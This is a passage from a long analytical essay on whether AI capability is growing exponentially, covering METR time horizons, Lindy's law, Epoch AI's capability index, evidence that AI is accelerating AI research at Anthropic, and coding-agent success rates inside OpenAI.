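By this rule, a trend that still looks straight at one work week rules out little more than a ceiling below about two work weeks. The graph so far would look nearly the same whether the ceiling was a month or a century. Once an S-curve passes half its ceiling, however, it quickly falls behind the exponential. Going from 50% of the ceiling to 90% takes just over three of the original doubling times, which is about 11 months if the doubling time is 3.6 months and 22 months if it is seven.

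### False alarms and Lindy's law

Alexander accepts that all exponential growth ends, but complains that people keep announcing the end at whatever moment they happen to be looking. The United Nations has repeatedly forecast that falling birth rates in various countries were about to level off, but they kept falling. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* (the essay gets the name wrong) forecast year after year that new solar installations would level off, but they kept growing. Alexander gives Ge and colleagues first place in this "Hall Of Fame" of mistaken forecasts, because the next model released landed well above their curve.

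These examples show that people can call the end of a trend too early, but not how often they do. Alexander picked them because the forecasters were wrong, and someone who had predicted that the airspeed record would stall at 3,500 km/h would have been right. Better evidence on AI comes from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected too little. The main exception was leaders of AI companies, who were slightly too optimistic. These results are a good reason to distrust a confident forecast of flattening, though they cover only a short period.

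Alexander suggests that someone who has no idea what drives a trend should use Lindy's law, by which a process will typically last about as long again as it has lasted already. The law applies because you are probably not seeing the trend at a special moment. If you are equally likely to come across it at any point in its life, there is a 50% chance that you are in the first half, with at least as much time ahead as behind. On that assumption, a trend that has lasted a years has a probability of a/(a + s) of lasting at least s more years.

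Alexander dates the AI trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old. It will end within two years only if at least seven ninths of its life is already over. The chance of that is 1 − 7/9, or 22%.

The 22% is less exact than it looks, because it depends on when the trend is taken to have started. Alexander mentions that one could also start from GPT-1, which the essay dates to 2017. The trend would then be nine years old, and the chance of its ending within two years would be 18%. But METR's horizons have grown faster since 2024, so one could equally say that the present trend is about two years old, which makes the chance 50%. Lindy's law provides no way to choose between these start dates. The odds it gives also cover any change in the trend's shape, including a further speed-up.

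The choice of distribution matters as much. Alexander assumes a Pareto distribution, in which long survival makes further survival more likely, and admits not knowing what this would mean for AI. The 22% comes from setting the distribution's exponent to 1. An exponent of 2 gives 1 − (7/9)², or 40%. Even if we accept Alexander's version, the middle 90% of its predictions for a seven-year-old trend run from about four more months to 133 more years.

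Lindy's law also fails badly for anything that wears out. A person who has lived 100 years will not live another 100. Bacteria growing in a dish use up some of the remaining space every hour, so the longer they have grown, the closer they are to the end of their growth. If AI progress depends on multiplying the money and electricity that go into it, then it is also using up its room to grow, and its long record is weaker evidence that it will continue.

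Alexander answers that Lindy's law is only for people who know nothing about the process. Anyone who knows something should model it, with numbers for things like data centers and better algorithms. According to the essay, forecasters who have done so think companies can keep scaling up at the current rate for another few years. Alexander therefore asks anyone who says AI will never reach some alarming level to produce such a model or accept the Lindy estimate. This seems a fair reply to people whose whole argument is that exponentials end. The demand applies just as much to people who are sure AI will reach that level, because a straight line on METR's graph isn't a model of the limits either.

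Even an early end to the trend would leave room for a lot of growth. Suppose the horizon is now one work week and the trend stops in two years. AI would by then be doing tasks that take people about 11 weeks if the horizon doubles every seven months, or about two years if it doubles every 3.6 months.

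## The case that the shape depends on the scale

METR and its critics disagree about which curve fits the time horizon, but both sides measure progress in minutes and hours. The same progress can have a different shape on another scale. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. According to Epoch AI, the top ECI score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024. METR's time horizons doubled every few months over roughly the same period.

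Both graphs can be right. On one view, "AI capability is growing exponentially" is neither true nor false until someone chooses a unit.

### A chess program on three scales

Chess players have Elo ratings, and the gap between two ratings predicts who will win. Every 400 points multiply the odds by ten:

odds of winning = 10^((R − S)/400)

Here R is the player's rating and S is the opponent's. Suppose that a program gains 200 points a year and always plays the same opponent, whose rating stays at 2,400. If we ignore draws, its record looks like this:

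| Year | Rating | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,600 | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 4 | 2,400 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 6 | 2,800 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 8 | 3,200 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

The program's rating rises in a straight line. Its odds of winning grow exponentially, doubling about every seven months, and its chance of winning follows an S-curve that is steepest in year four. The S-curve flattens only because the chance of winning can't exceed 100%. By its rating, the program improves as steadily in year eight as in year one.

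The same thing can happen to any measure of ability. Let g be a function that preserves order, meaning that g(x) is larger than g(y) whenever x is larger than y. If we replace every score x with g(x), the ranking of the models stays the same but the curve changes. A straight line becomes an exponential if g(x) = 2^x, and an S-curve if g is METR's function σ. With the right g, it can become any curve that always rises.

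We can't tell whether AI capability is growing linearly or exponentially just from knowing which models are better. To call the growth linear, we need to know that equal gaps on the scale are equal gains in ability, and to call it exponential, we need to know what "twice as capable" means.

### How Epoch AI builds its index

A single benchmark covers only a narrow range of ability, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for joining many benchmarks into one long scale. The ECI was developed from this method.

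They borrowed the idea from item response theory, which testing experts developed to compare students who had taken different exams. If some students took both exams and did much worse on the second, the second is probably harder, and everyone who took it deserves credit for that. The version for AI uses this formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. In Epoch AI's example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but α is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At 150 it should score 59% and 72%.

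A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and the Epoch AI index now uses 41. The calculation does not use release dates, so it does not force capability to rise in a straight line.

It also doesn't fully determine the scale. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty doesn't change C − D, and doubling them all while halving every slope doesn't change the predicted scores either. Researchers therefore have to choose a zero and a unit. Ho and colleagues set the WinoGrande benchmark's difficulty to zero and its slope to one, while Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the choice of zero is arbitrary, percentage differences in capability are meaningless. GPT-5 is 46% above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the first scale (2.65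 against 1.81) and 15% above it on the second.

Shifting or resizing a scale at least keeps a straight line straight. But we can also write c for e^C and d for e^D, which turns the formula into

score/(1 − score) = (c/d)^α

This leaves every model's predicted score on every benchmark unchanged. Yet if C rises linearly, c grows exponentially. We could not determine from any benchmark result which of the two is the real capability.

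The new formula is nearly the same as the one METR uses, p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β, with the time horizon h in place of c and the human time t in place of d. (METR gives each AI its own slope, but Epoch AI gives one to each benchmark.) However, METR reports h, while Epoch AI reports something much more like its logarithm. Human time also ties METR's scale to a quantity outside the AI results, and the ECI has no such link.

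Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear in the sense that going from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as going from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. But the claim about impressiveness depends on the choice of the function σ, and Ho and colleagues found that a different function, a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, fitted the scores about as well.

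People's impressions don't settle the matter either. On Ho and colleagues' scale, capability rose by about 0.6 units from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and by about one unit from GPT-4 to GPT-5, although many people found the earlier step more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may have made the later step feel smaller, or that their own estimates for the older models may be unreliable.

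### Turning capability into hours

Ho and colleagues also compared their capability scores with METR's time horizons, and found this relationship:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

They fitted it to about 60% of the models that METR had measured and kept the rest as a test. It accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. For three well-known models it gives:

| Model | Capability C | ECI | Horizon from the formula | METR's horizon |
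|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 126 | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 147 | 108 minutes | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 150 | 181 minutes | 137 minutes |

In this formula, each extra 0.19 units of C doubles the horizon, whether from two minutes to four minutes or from two hours to four hours. That increase equals about 4.5 points on the ECI, close to the five points that Epoch AI gives.

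Capability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Ho and colleagues translate this into a horizon that doubles about every five months, but their formula gives about four, as one of their footnotes shows. At 0.55 units a year, the horizon grows by a factor of e^(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, each year, so it doubles every 4.1 months. Five months matches the slow end of the interval, 0.45 units a year.

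Later data support the same conclusion. Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI that includes results from internal benchmarks. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistical consultant who has worked with METR and Epoch AI, finds that a linear fit to those scores explains more than 99% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The fit predicts a horizon of 40 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, well beyond what METR's tasks could reliably measure at the time.

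Individual models can deviate from the relationship. Claude Opus 4.5 has almost exactly the same ECI as GPT-5, but METR estimates its horizon at about five hours, more than twice GPT-5's. The two measures use different tests, and a model can be better at one kind than the other.

Still, the straight line and the exponential largely describe the same trend. At 14 points a year, the ECI would rise by 42 points in three years. Since five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, that is equivalent to a 340-fold increase in the time horizon. Someone who finds the 42-point forecast reassuring and the 340-fold forecast alarming is reacting to the choice of scale.

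### Where a tenfold increase is a small step

The two scales match only if every doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. The statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian tested this in October 2026 on METR's results for 26 AIs and 228 tasks. They used item response theory to estimate how hard each task is for AI from which AIs pass it. They estimated these difficulties jointly with a spline, a flexible curve that relates difficulty to how long a task takes humans and can change slope to fit the data.

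The curve is almost flat between two and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes three. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly evenly with the logarithm of human time. Getting from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's graph. *How to game the METR plot* had reported part of this problem in 2025, that METR's straight-line relation between success and the logarithm of task length appeared to fit well only for tasks under a minute.

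A flexible curve can easily fit noise. To guard against this, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly hid about a fifth of the groups of related tasks and predicted how the AIs would do on them. Their curve was more accurate than a standard version of METR's formula on all 12 measures, though for most individual AIs the difference was within the margin of error. Much of the gain came from AIs with horizons between two and 15 minutes, and some of the new horizons for these AIs fall outside METR's 95% intervals. In March, METR had thought it fairly unlikely that letting difficulty differ from human time would change the results that much.

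Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and one of their results partly vindicates METR's graph. They took each AI's estimated ability, the counterpart of C, and chose the zero and unit that best matched these abilities to the logarithms of METR's horizons. The two sets of numbers agreed almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996, and more closely than METR's horizons agreed with the corrected ones. METR's points may therefore measure ability well even where the labels in minutes are misleading.

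Their spline ends at 30 hours, the length of METR's longest task at the time. Beyond that, difficulty could level off again, making a jump from a day to a week a small improvement in ability, or rise steeply, making it a large one. A straight line on METR's graph would fit either case, so someone will have to repeat the test on METR's newer, longer tasks to find out.

### What human time can and cannot measure

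People who take the exponential seriously can reasonably reply that hours are a real unit because they have a true zero and two hours are twice as long as one. ECI points have neither property. Employers also pay for work by the hour, so the length of a task has a practical meaning that a benchmark score lacks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) similarly argues that human time is a common measure for very different tasks, and that it shows such a clear trend that it probably measures something real.

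If the horizon has kept a fairly constant doubling time, this reply is right that something real has grown exponentially. It is harder to tell whether intelligence, or AI's effect on the world, grows in proportion to task length.

Intelligence probably doesn't rise in proportion to task length. A slightly harder puzzle can take ten times as long, and an expert may finish in an hour what takes a beginner a working week, but we don't usually conclude that the expert is 40 times as intelligent. If hours were units of intelligence, the gain of about seven hours from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, two successive versions of one product, would be larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. That is hard to believe, even if METR's figures for both models are exactly right.

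Measuring tasks by how long they take people also misses some kinds of progress. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* notes that AI fails at some simple spatial tasks that people can do quickly, and can quickly do other tasks that would take people an extremely long time. An AI that learned the spatial tasks would have gained an important ability, but its time horizon might hardly change because the tasks are short.

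Impact need not be proportional to task length either. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since people could divide them up. The horizon is therefore a poor measure of how much work AI can do in total. If it grows from a day to a week, an office whose jobs all take less than a day might gain little, but a laboratory that needs someone to carry out a week-long experiment might gain more than it did from all the earlier growth. Because of such thresholds, results can change suddenly even when capability grows steadily, whatever scale is used to measure it.

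The claim that AI capability is growing exponentially is well supported if "capability" means the time horizon. If it means intelligence or usefulness in general, the graph supports neither exponential nor linear growth.

### What holds on every scale

Stretching the axis cannot change which of two models scores higher on a test. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models, using only the order of the scores. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, and 0.68 for pairs that tested different kinds of skill. So models that do better on one test tend to do better on others, whatever scale we use. The order can still depend on what is in the tests, as it does for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

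The date at which AI overtakes people doesn't depend on the units either. A chess program passes the world champion on the same day whether we count rating points or odds, because stretching the scale doesn't change which player is ahead. This matters because the argument about superhuman AI is mostly about whether and when AI will surpass people. Only the word "substantially" in the usual definition of superhuman AI requires some idea of how far ahead AI is.

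Epoch AI warns that the slope of an ECI trend means nothing by itself, and that only a change in the slope shows faster or slower progress. A sudden change looks much the same on every reasonable scale. Suppose progress jumps overnight from six ECI points a year to 14. Any smooth stretching of the axis multiplies the slopes just before and just after the jump by the same number, so the pace still rises by a factor of 2.3.

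Whether a gradual change counts as a speed-up depends on the scale. The chess program gains a steady 200 rating points a year, but its odds of winning rise by more each year. Anyone who reports a gradual speed-up in AI therefore has to name the scale and stick to it. This is hard because Epoch AI recalculates its scores as new results come in, which can slightly change the ECI of old models, and METR has changed its set of tasks twice in 2026.

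## Whether progress is speeding up, and what drives it

Steady progress appears as a straight line on the ECI and on METR's graph, which has a logarithmic axis. If the line bends upward, progress is speeding up. There is good evidence that the line has become steeper since 2024, but what comes next is less clear. Progress may have sped up once and settled at the faster pace. It may keep accelerating because AI now helps to build better AI. Or it may slow down when companies can no longer multiply the money and chips they put in.

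### Eight curves and four measures

METR suspected a speed-up in its first report on time horizons, but it had only six data points, according to *METR Time Horizons*. Epoch AI ran a more thorough test in April 2026, using four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics results that Epoch AI built much like the ECI, and a similar index for WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

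Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure:

| Curve | Pace of progress |
|---|---|
| One straight line | Constant |
| Two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest | Constant within each group |
| A line with at most one corner | Changes once, if at all |
| A line with a logarithmic term | Rises, but by less and less |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | Rises at a rate that depends on the power |
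| Exponential | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | Becomes infinite on a particular date |

Because Epoch AI used the logarithm of the time horizon, the exponential curve there would mean that the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

To compare the curves, Epoch AI fitted each one to the early models and used it to predict the later ones. It then added the next model to the early group and repeated this. It judged the curves mainly by how far off their predictions were over the following six months.

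All the measures except WeirdML showed strong evidence of a speed-up. The two separate lines gave the best predictions for those three. Reasoning models started higher than other models and then improved two to three times as fast. The result also held when Epoch AI smoothed the data into daily values, so it is not just a side effect of companies releasing models more often.

Epoch AI could not single out one law of growth, however, because on each measure several other upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well. Long-range forecasts therefore remain very uncertain. The two lines imply that reasoning models will keep improving at their present pace, while the hyperbola implies that progress will grow without bound within a finite time.

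A single straight line fitted WeirdML best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies have not focused their recent training on such conditions. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning models. But the exception fits a broader concern that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks outside programming and mathematics. The three measures that sped up concentrate on those two fields, where software can easily check the answers.

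### The pace of the ECI record

Estimates of the speed-up also depend on when it began. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI put the change in April 2024, with the best models gaining about 8 ECI points a year before then and about 15 afterward. The trend of 14 points a year instead starts in September 2024, with OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, the first reasoning models. For models without reasoning, Epoch AI finds a pace of only 6 points a year. (The 6 is not simply the old pace, since it includes models such as GPT-4.5 that came out after o1.)

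For almost two years, the record stayed close to a line rising 14 points a year from o1-mini. It rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 ten months later, or 15 points a year. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then took the record with 166. The line would reach 166 in October 2026, so that score was roughly on schedule.

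The next models may no longer fit the line. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) names those two as the leaders in November. The website Globaia, which plots Epoch AI's data, puts the record score at 174. That would be 24 points above GPT-5 after 15 months, or 19 points a year.

Some of this jump may come from a change in scoring. Epoch AI switched the ECI to a new statistical method on 4 November, and old models' scores have changed too. Globaia gives the original GPT-4 a score of 122, while Epoch AI's earlier table gives it 126. One or two record scores on a revised scale are weak evidence of a second speed-up.

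### What the growth runs on

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in *Import AI 458* that progress will continue because AI's performance grows "somewhat predictably" with resources such as computing power and data. But companies have been multiplying those resources. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing power grows about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

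Revenue pays for part of this. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of this acceleration came from Anthropic becoming a larger part of the total. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total could grow faster without either company speeding up.

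The second driver is better algorithms, which let a company get the same performance from less computing power, or better performance from the same amount. Researchers combine the two drivers into *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If computing power quadruples in a year and better algorithms make each unit four times as useful, effective compute grows 16-fold.

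The third driver is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which helps explain why progress sped up most clearly in mathematics and programming. Its effect is hard to isolate, though, because within the same few months companies also began to let models reason at length and to use more computing power on each answer.

If steady progress depends on inputs that grow exponentially, it will slow when the inputs grow more slowly. If the 16-fold yearly growth in the example adds 14 points to the ECI, and every quadrupling of effective compute adds the same number of points, then each quadrupling adds seven. If companies stopped adding computing power while their algorithms kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would quadruple each year instead of growing 16-fold, and the ECI would rise by seven points a year instead of 14. At five points per doubling, the time horizon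 would then double about every eight and a half months instead of every four.

Adding the same amount of computing power every year would not keep up the pace either. A company that went from one unit to two, then three, then four would increase its computing power by 100% in the first year, 50% in the second and about 33% in the third.

If Anthropic's yearly bill of about $40 billion kept growing fourfold each year, it would reach $2.6 trillion in three years, so that pace has to slow. This doesn't mean that AI progress is about to stall. Epoch AI studied whether shortages of computing power, electricity or data could stop current trends from continuing until 2030, and judged that each could probably be overcome.

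### How AI could speed up its own improvement

So far we have assumed that people discover better algorithms at a steady rate. If AI does more of the research, that rate could rise as AI improves, and the better algorithms would in turn improve AI further. An *intelligence explosion* would occur if this feedback loop were strong enough to keep progress accelerating.

The loop also has a brake. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work. A simple model, of a kind that economists use for growth driven by research, sets the two effects against each other:

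growth rate of A = k · A^λ / A^β = k · A^(λ−β)

A is capability, measured on a scale where doubling is meaningful, such as effective compute. ECI points would not work, because their zero is arbitrary. The model assumes that the stock of chips stays fixed and that AI does the research, so research effort is proportional to A. The constant k sets the starting pace.

The exponent λ measures the return to research effort. If doubling the effort doubles the rate of improvement, λ is 1, and if it makes improvement only 1.4 times as fast, λ is about 0.5. The exponent β measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as A grows. If λ and β are equal, the two effects cancel and capability grows exponentially.

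If λ − β is 0.2, every doubling of capability multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or 1.15, and the next doubling takes 13% less time. If λ − β is −0.2, the next doubling takes 15% longer. Small as these changes are, they add up. The table shows how many months each doubling takes if the first takes a year:

| Doubling | λ − β = 0.2 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12.0 | 12 | 12.0 |
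| 2nd | 10.4 | 12 | 13.8 |
| 3rd | 9.1 | 12 | 15.8 |
| 4th | 7.9 | 12 | 18.2 |
| 5th | 6.9 | 12 | 20.9 |
| 6th | 6.0 | 12 | 24.0 |
| All six | 52 | 72 | 105 |

With 0.2, each doubling takes less time than the last, and capability in the model becomes infinite in less than eight years. In reality, something would stop the growth or break the model first. With −0.2, each doubling takes longer than the last, but capability still grows without limit. An increase of about a thousandfold takes 20 years at −0.2, ten years at zero and just under six at 0.2.

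A shortage of chips can change which column applies. Suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 0.6, so λ − β is 0.2. These figures assume that research effort grows in proportion to the number of AI researchers, but researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If chips matter as much as labor and only labor increases, four times the labor gives only twice the effective effort. This halves λ to 0.4, so λ − β becomes −0.2 and the same AI would produce a slowdown instead of an explosion.

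### Twice as fast at Anthropic

The most direct public evidence on this loop comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic. METR's staff spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considers this estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

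The main public evidence on whether progress is speeding up comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR estimates that scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data, which include some models that are not public, give factors between 1.1 and 2.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the estimate was about 1.7 before the latest internal models were added. With public models alone, one could still argue that scores jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and that the pace did not otherwise change.

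The factor falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. Anthropic may also have been catching up. On Epoch AI's public scores, its best model gained about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and then about 22 a year up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic began that second period three points behind OpenAI and ended it with the record. The record across all companies rose by about 15 points a year in the first period and 18 in the second, so the field as a whole seems to have sped up less than Anthropic did, though differences between single scores are noisy.

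METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It is more confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Anthropic's training compute was growing no faster than before, which *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports. The AI still works mainly as an assistant, and METR found that it could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

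Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to avoid helping its competitors. METR took no payment from Anthropic. One member of its team had declined a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. The redactions matter most for the 80% figure, because the published benchmark scores can show that progress sped up but not why.

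If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have increased researchers' output much more than twofold, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If computing power and better algorithms each used to contribute one unit of progress per year, doubling the total to four without faster growth in computing power requires three units from algorithms. If research depends equally on labor and on chips for experiments, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes nine (3²) times the labor.

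Cotra's own range is four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten by now because the easy ideas are gone. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. Such self-reports and counts of code are both weak support. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day, but says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. The result also depends heavily on the size of the speed-up. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the same calculation gives 1.8², or about three times the labor.

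### What this says about an intelligence explosion

Cotra warns in an essay that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the doubled pace could also be a one-off gain. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who studies the feedback loop at the research group Forethought, takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon be able to do all AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating.

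Davidson breaks the loop into three links. In the first, a higher ECI score gives a company more research labor. METR's results suggest this link is much stronger than Davidson had thought, because about two years' worth of ordinary progress on the ECI came with a very large increase in labor.

A shortage of chips would matter at the next link, from more labor to more total research effort. Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the most extreme view, that extra labor barely helps unless computing power grows faster too. Davidson first wrote that the finding ruled out such views, then softened the claim six days later. The finding doesn't test the more moderate view, which Davidson finds more plausible, that chips would limit progress to several times today's pace. Some new algorithms may also work only at larger scales of training, so researchers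 could not find or use them without more chips. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

The last link is from total effort back to a higher ECI score. Davidson points out that people who doubt that AI caused the speed-up may have to treat this link as stronger, because if progress became faster without much more research effort, each unit of effort must have produced more than expected. Anyone who accepts that progress became faster therefore has to raise their estimate of at least one link, unless hiring or computing power for experiments also sped up significantly.

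A stronger link anywhere in the loop raises λ − β, but the explosion depends on whether λ − β is above zero. METR's evidence does not settle that, because it covers one year at one company, when people still directed the research and the supply of chips was still growing. Davidson concludes that the outcome "could still go either way".

Even without an explosion, a large one-off speed-up is possible. In the first version, Davidson estimated that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast. If progress were three times as fast as it has been since September 2024, the ECI would rise by 42 points a year, and the time horizon would double about every six weeks.

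## Whether the trend holds for real work

AI has improved fastest on tasks that software can score, and few jobs consist of those. METR warns that an eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean AI can do eight hours of a professional's ordinary work. METR's test tasks come with full instructions and a definite standard of success, while most jobs depend on colleagues, unwritten background knowledge and standards that a program can't check. METR found that AI agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when it judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring.

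People therefore agree that AI is worse at real work than at tests, but they disagree about whether it is also improving more slowly at real work.

### A lower level or a slower pace

In July 2025 METR looked beyond its own tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimates horizons from existing benchmarks in several fields. For many of them METR had to estimate how long the tasks take people, and it warns that any single result is noisy. The broad pattern was this:

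| Domain | 50% horizon of the best models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, contest mathematics, science questions | roughly 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating ordinary programs and websites | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's self-driving | measured by a different method | about 20 months |

AI systems were weak at operating programs partly because they clicked the mouse inaccurately, which caused 75% of the failures examined on one of the benchmarks. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, though the pace varied a lot. Self-driving improved about 1.5-fold a year, while a horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year.

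A lower level and a slower pace have very different consequences. If two horizons double equally fast and one is a fixed number of times shorter, the shorter one is simply late:

delay = d · log2(gap)

AI's performance at operating programs trailed its performance in the leading domains by a factor of about 50, or 5.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, that is a lag of just under two years, in line with METR's own estimate. A constant 32-fold gap is five doublings, which is a lag of a year and a half if the doubling time is 3.6 months and almost three years if it is seven.

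If AI improves more slowly at real work than on tests, the delay between the two grows over time. For example, if time horizons double every four months on tests and every eight months at work, a 32-fold gap becomes a 256-fold gap after two years and keeps growing. Both trends are still exponential, but a forecast for real work based on the test trend would be badly wrong.

We can't tell from METR's study which of these describes real work, because almost all its data come from benchmarks. METR writes that it doesn't know whether the gap between benchmarks and real tasks is "a constant-factor or rate difference". It also suspects that people tend to build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon, which would make growth look faster than it is elsewhere. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, barely appear in the data.

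The computer-use figures also date from March 2025, when the best horizon was about two minutes. If it had doubled every four months, it would have reached about an hour by November 2026, but that is an extrapolation. METR still refers readers to the 2025 study for its comparison of domains.

### Coding agents inside OpenAI

Better evidence on real work comes from AI companies, whose own researchers now hand much of their programming to AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, updates a September report with the same main title. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

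| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are large gains in seven months, but both the human times and the successes are measured less strictly than METR's. In September, OpenAI described using an AI classifier to judge whether agents had done what researchers asked. It sorted tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need, and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. This may overstate the agents' success rate, since vague requests are probably both the hardest to judge and the hardest to fulfil.

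The averages also combine kinds of work with very different success rates. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users.

This unevenness matters for the trend because researchers choose what to delegate. Suppose half the tasks in some band are monitoring and half are inference code. The average success rate is then 52%. If monitoring rises to 80% of the tasks, the average goes up to 68%, although the agents are no better at anything. OpenAI did see a notable increase in monitoring between January and August. But it also found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which could pull the success rate down even as the agents improve. The two effects may partly cancel, and nobody can say by how much without giving successive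 models the same fixed set of tasks. (Researchers presumably also keep back jobs that they expect an agent to botch, so 46% is not the success rate on *all* research work of that length.)

Much of the agents' usefulness also depends on people stepping in. According to the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one intervention, so counting only unassisted successes would have cut the success rate on these tasks by more than half. In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks of up to a few days. It could make that claim partly because the intern works under human direction.

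An agent that often fails can still be worth a lot of money to someone who can spot the failures. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents.

### Naam's comparison

The writer Ramez Naam thinks company data like these refute the best-known forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam estimates the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google. The Google data come from the document Google published with Gemini 4 Argon. Naam then compares these internal horizons with those implied by the models' ECI scores, using the link between the ECI and METR's time horizon.

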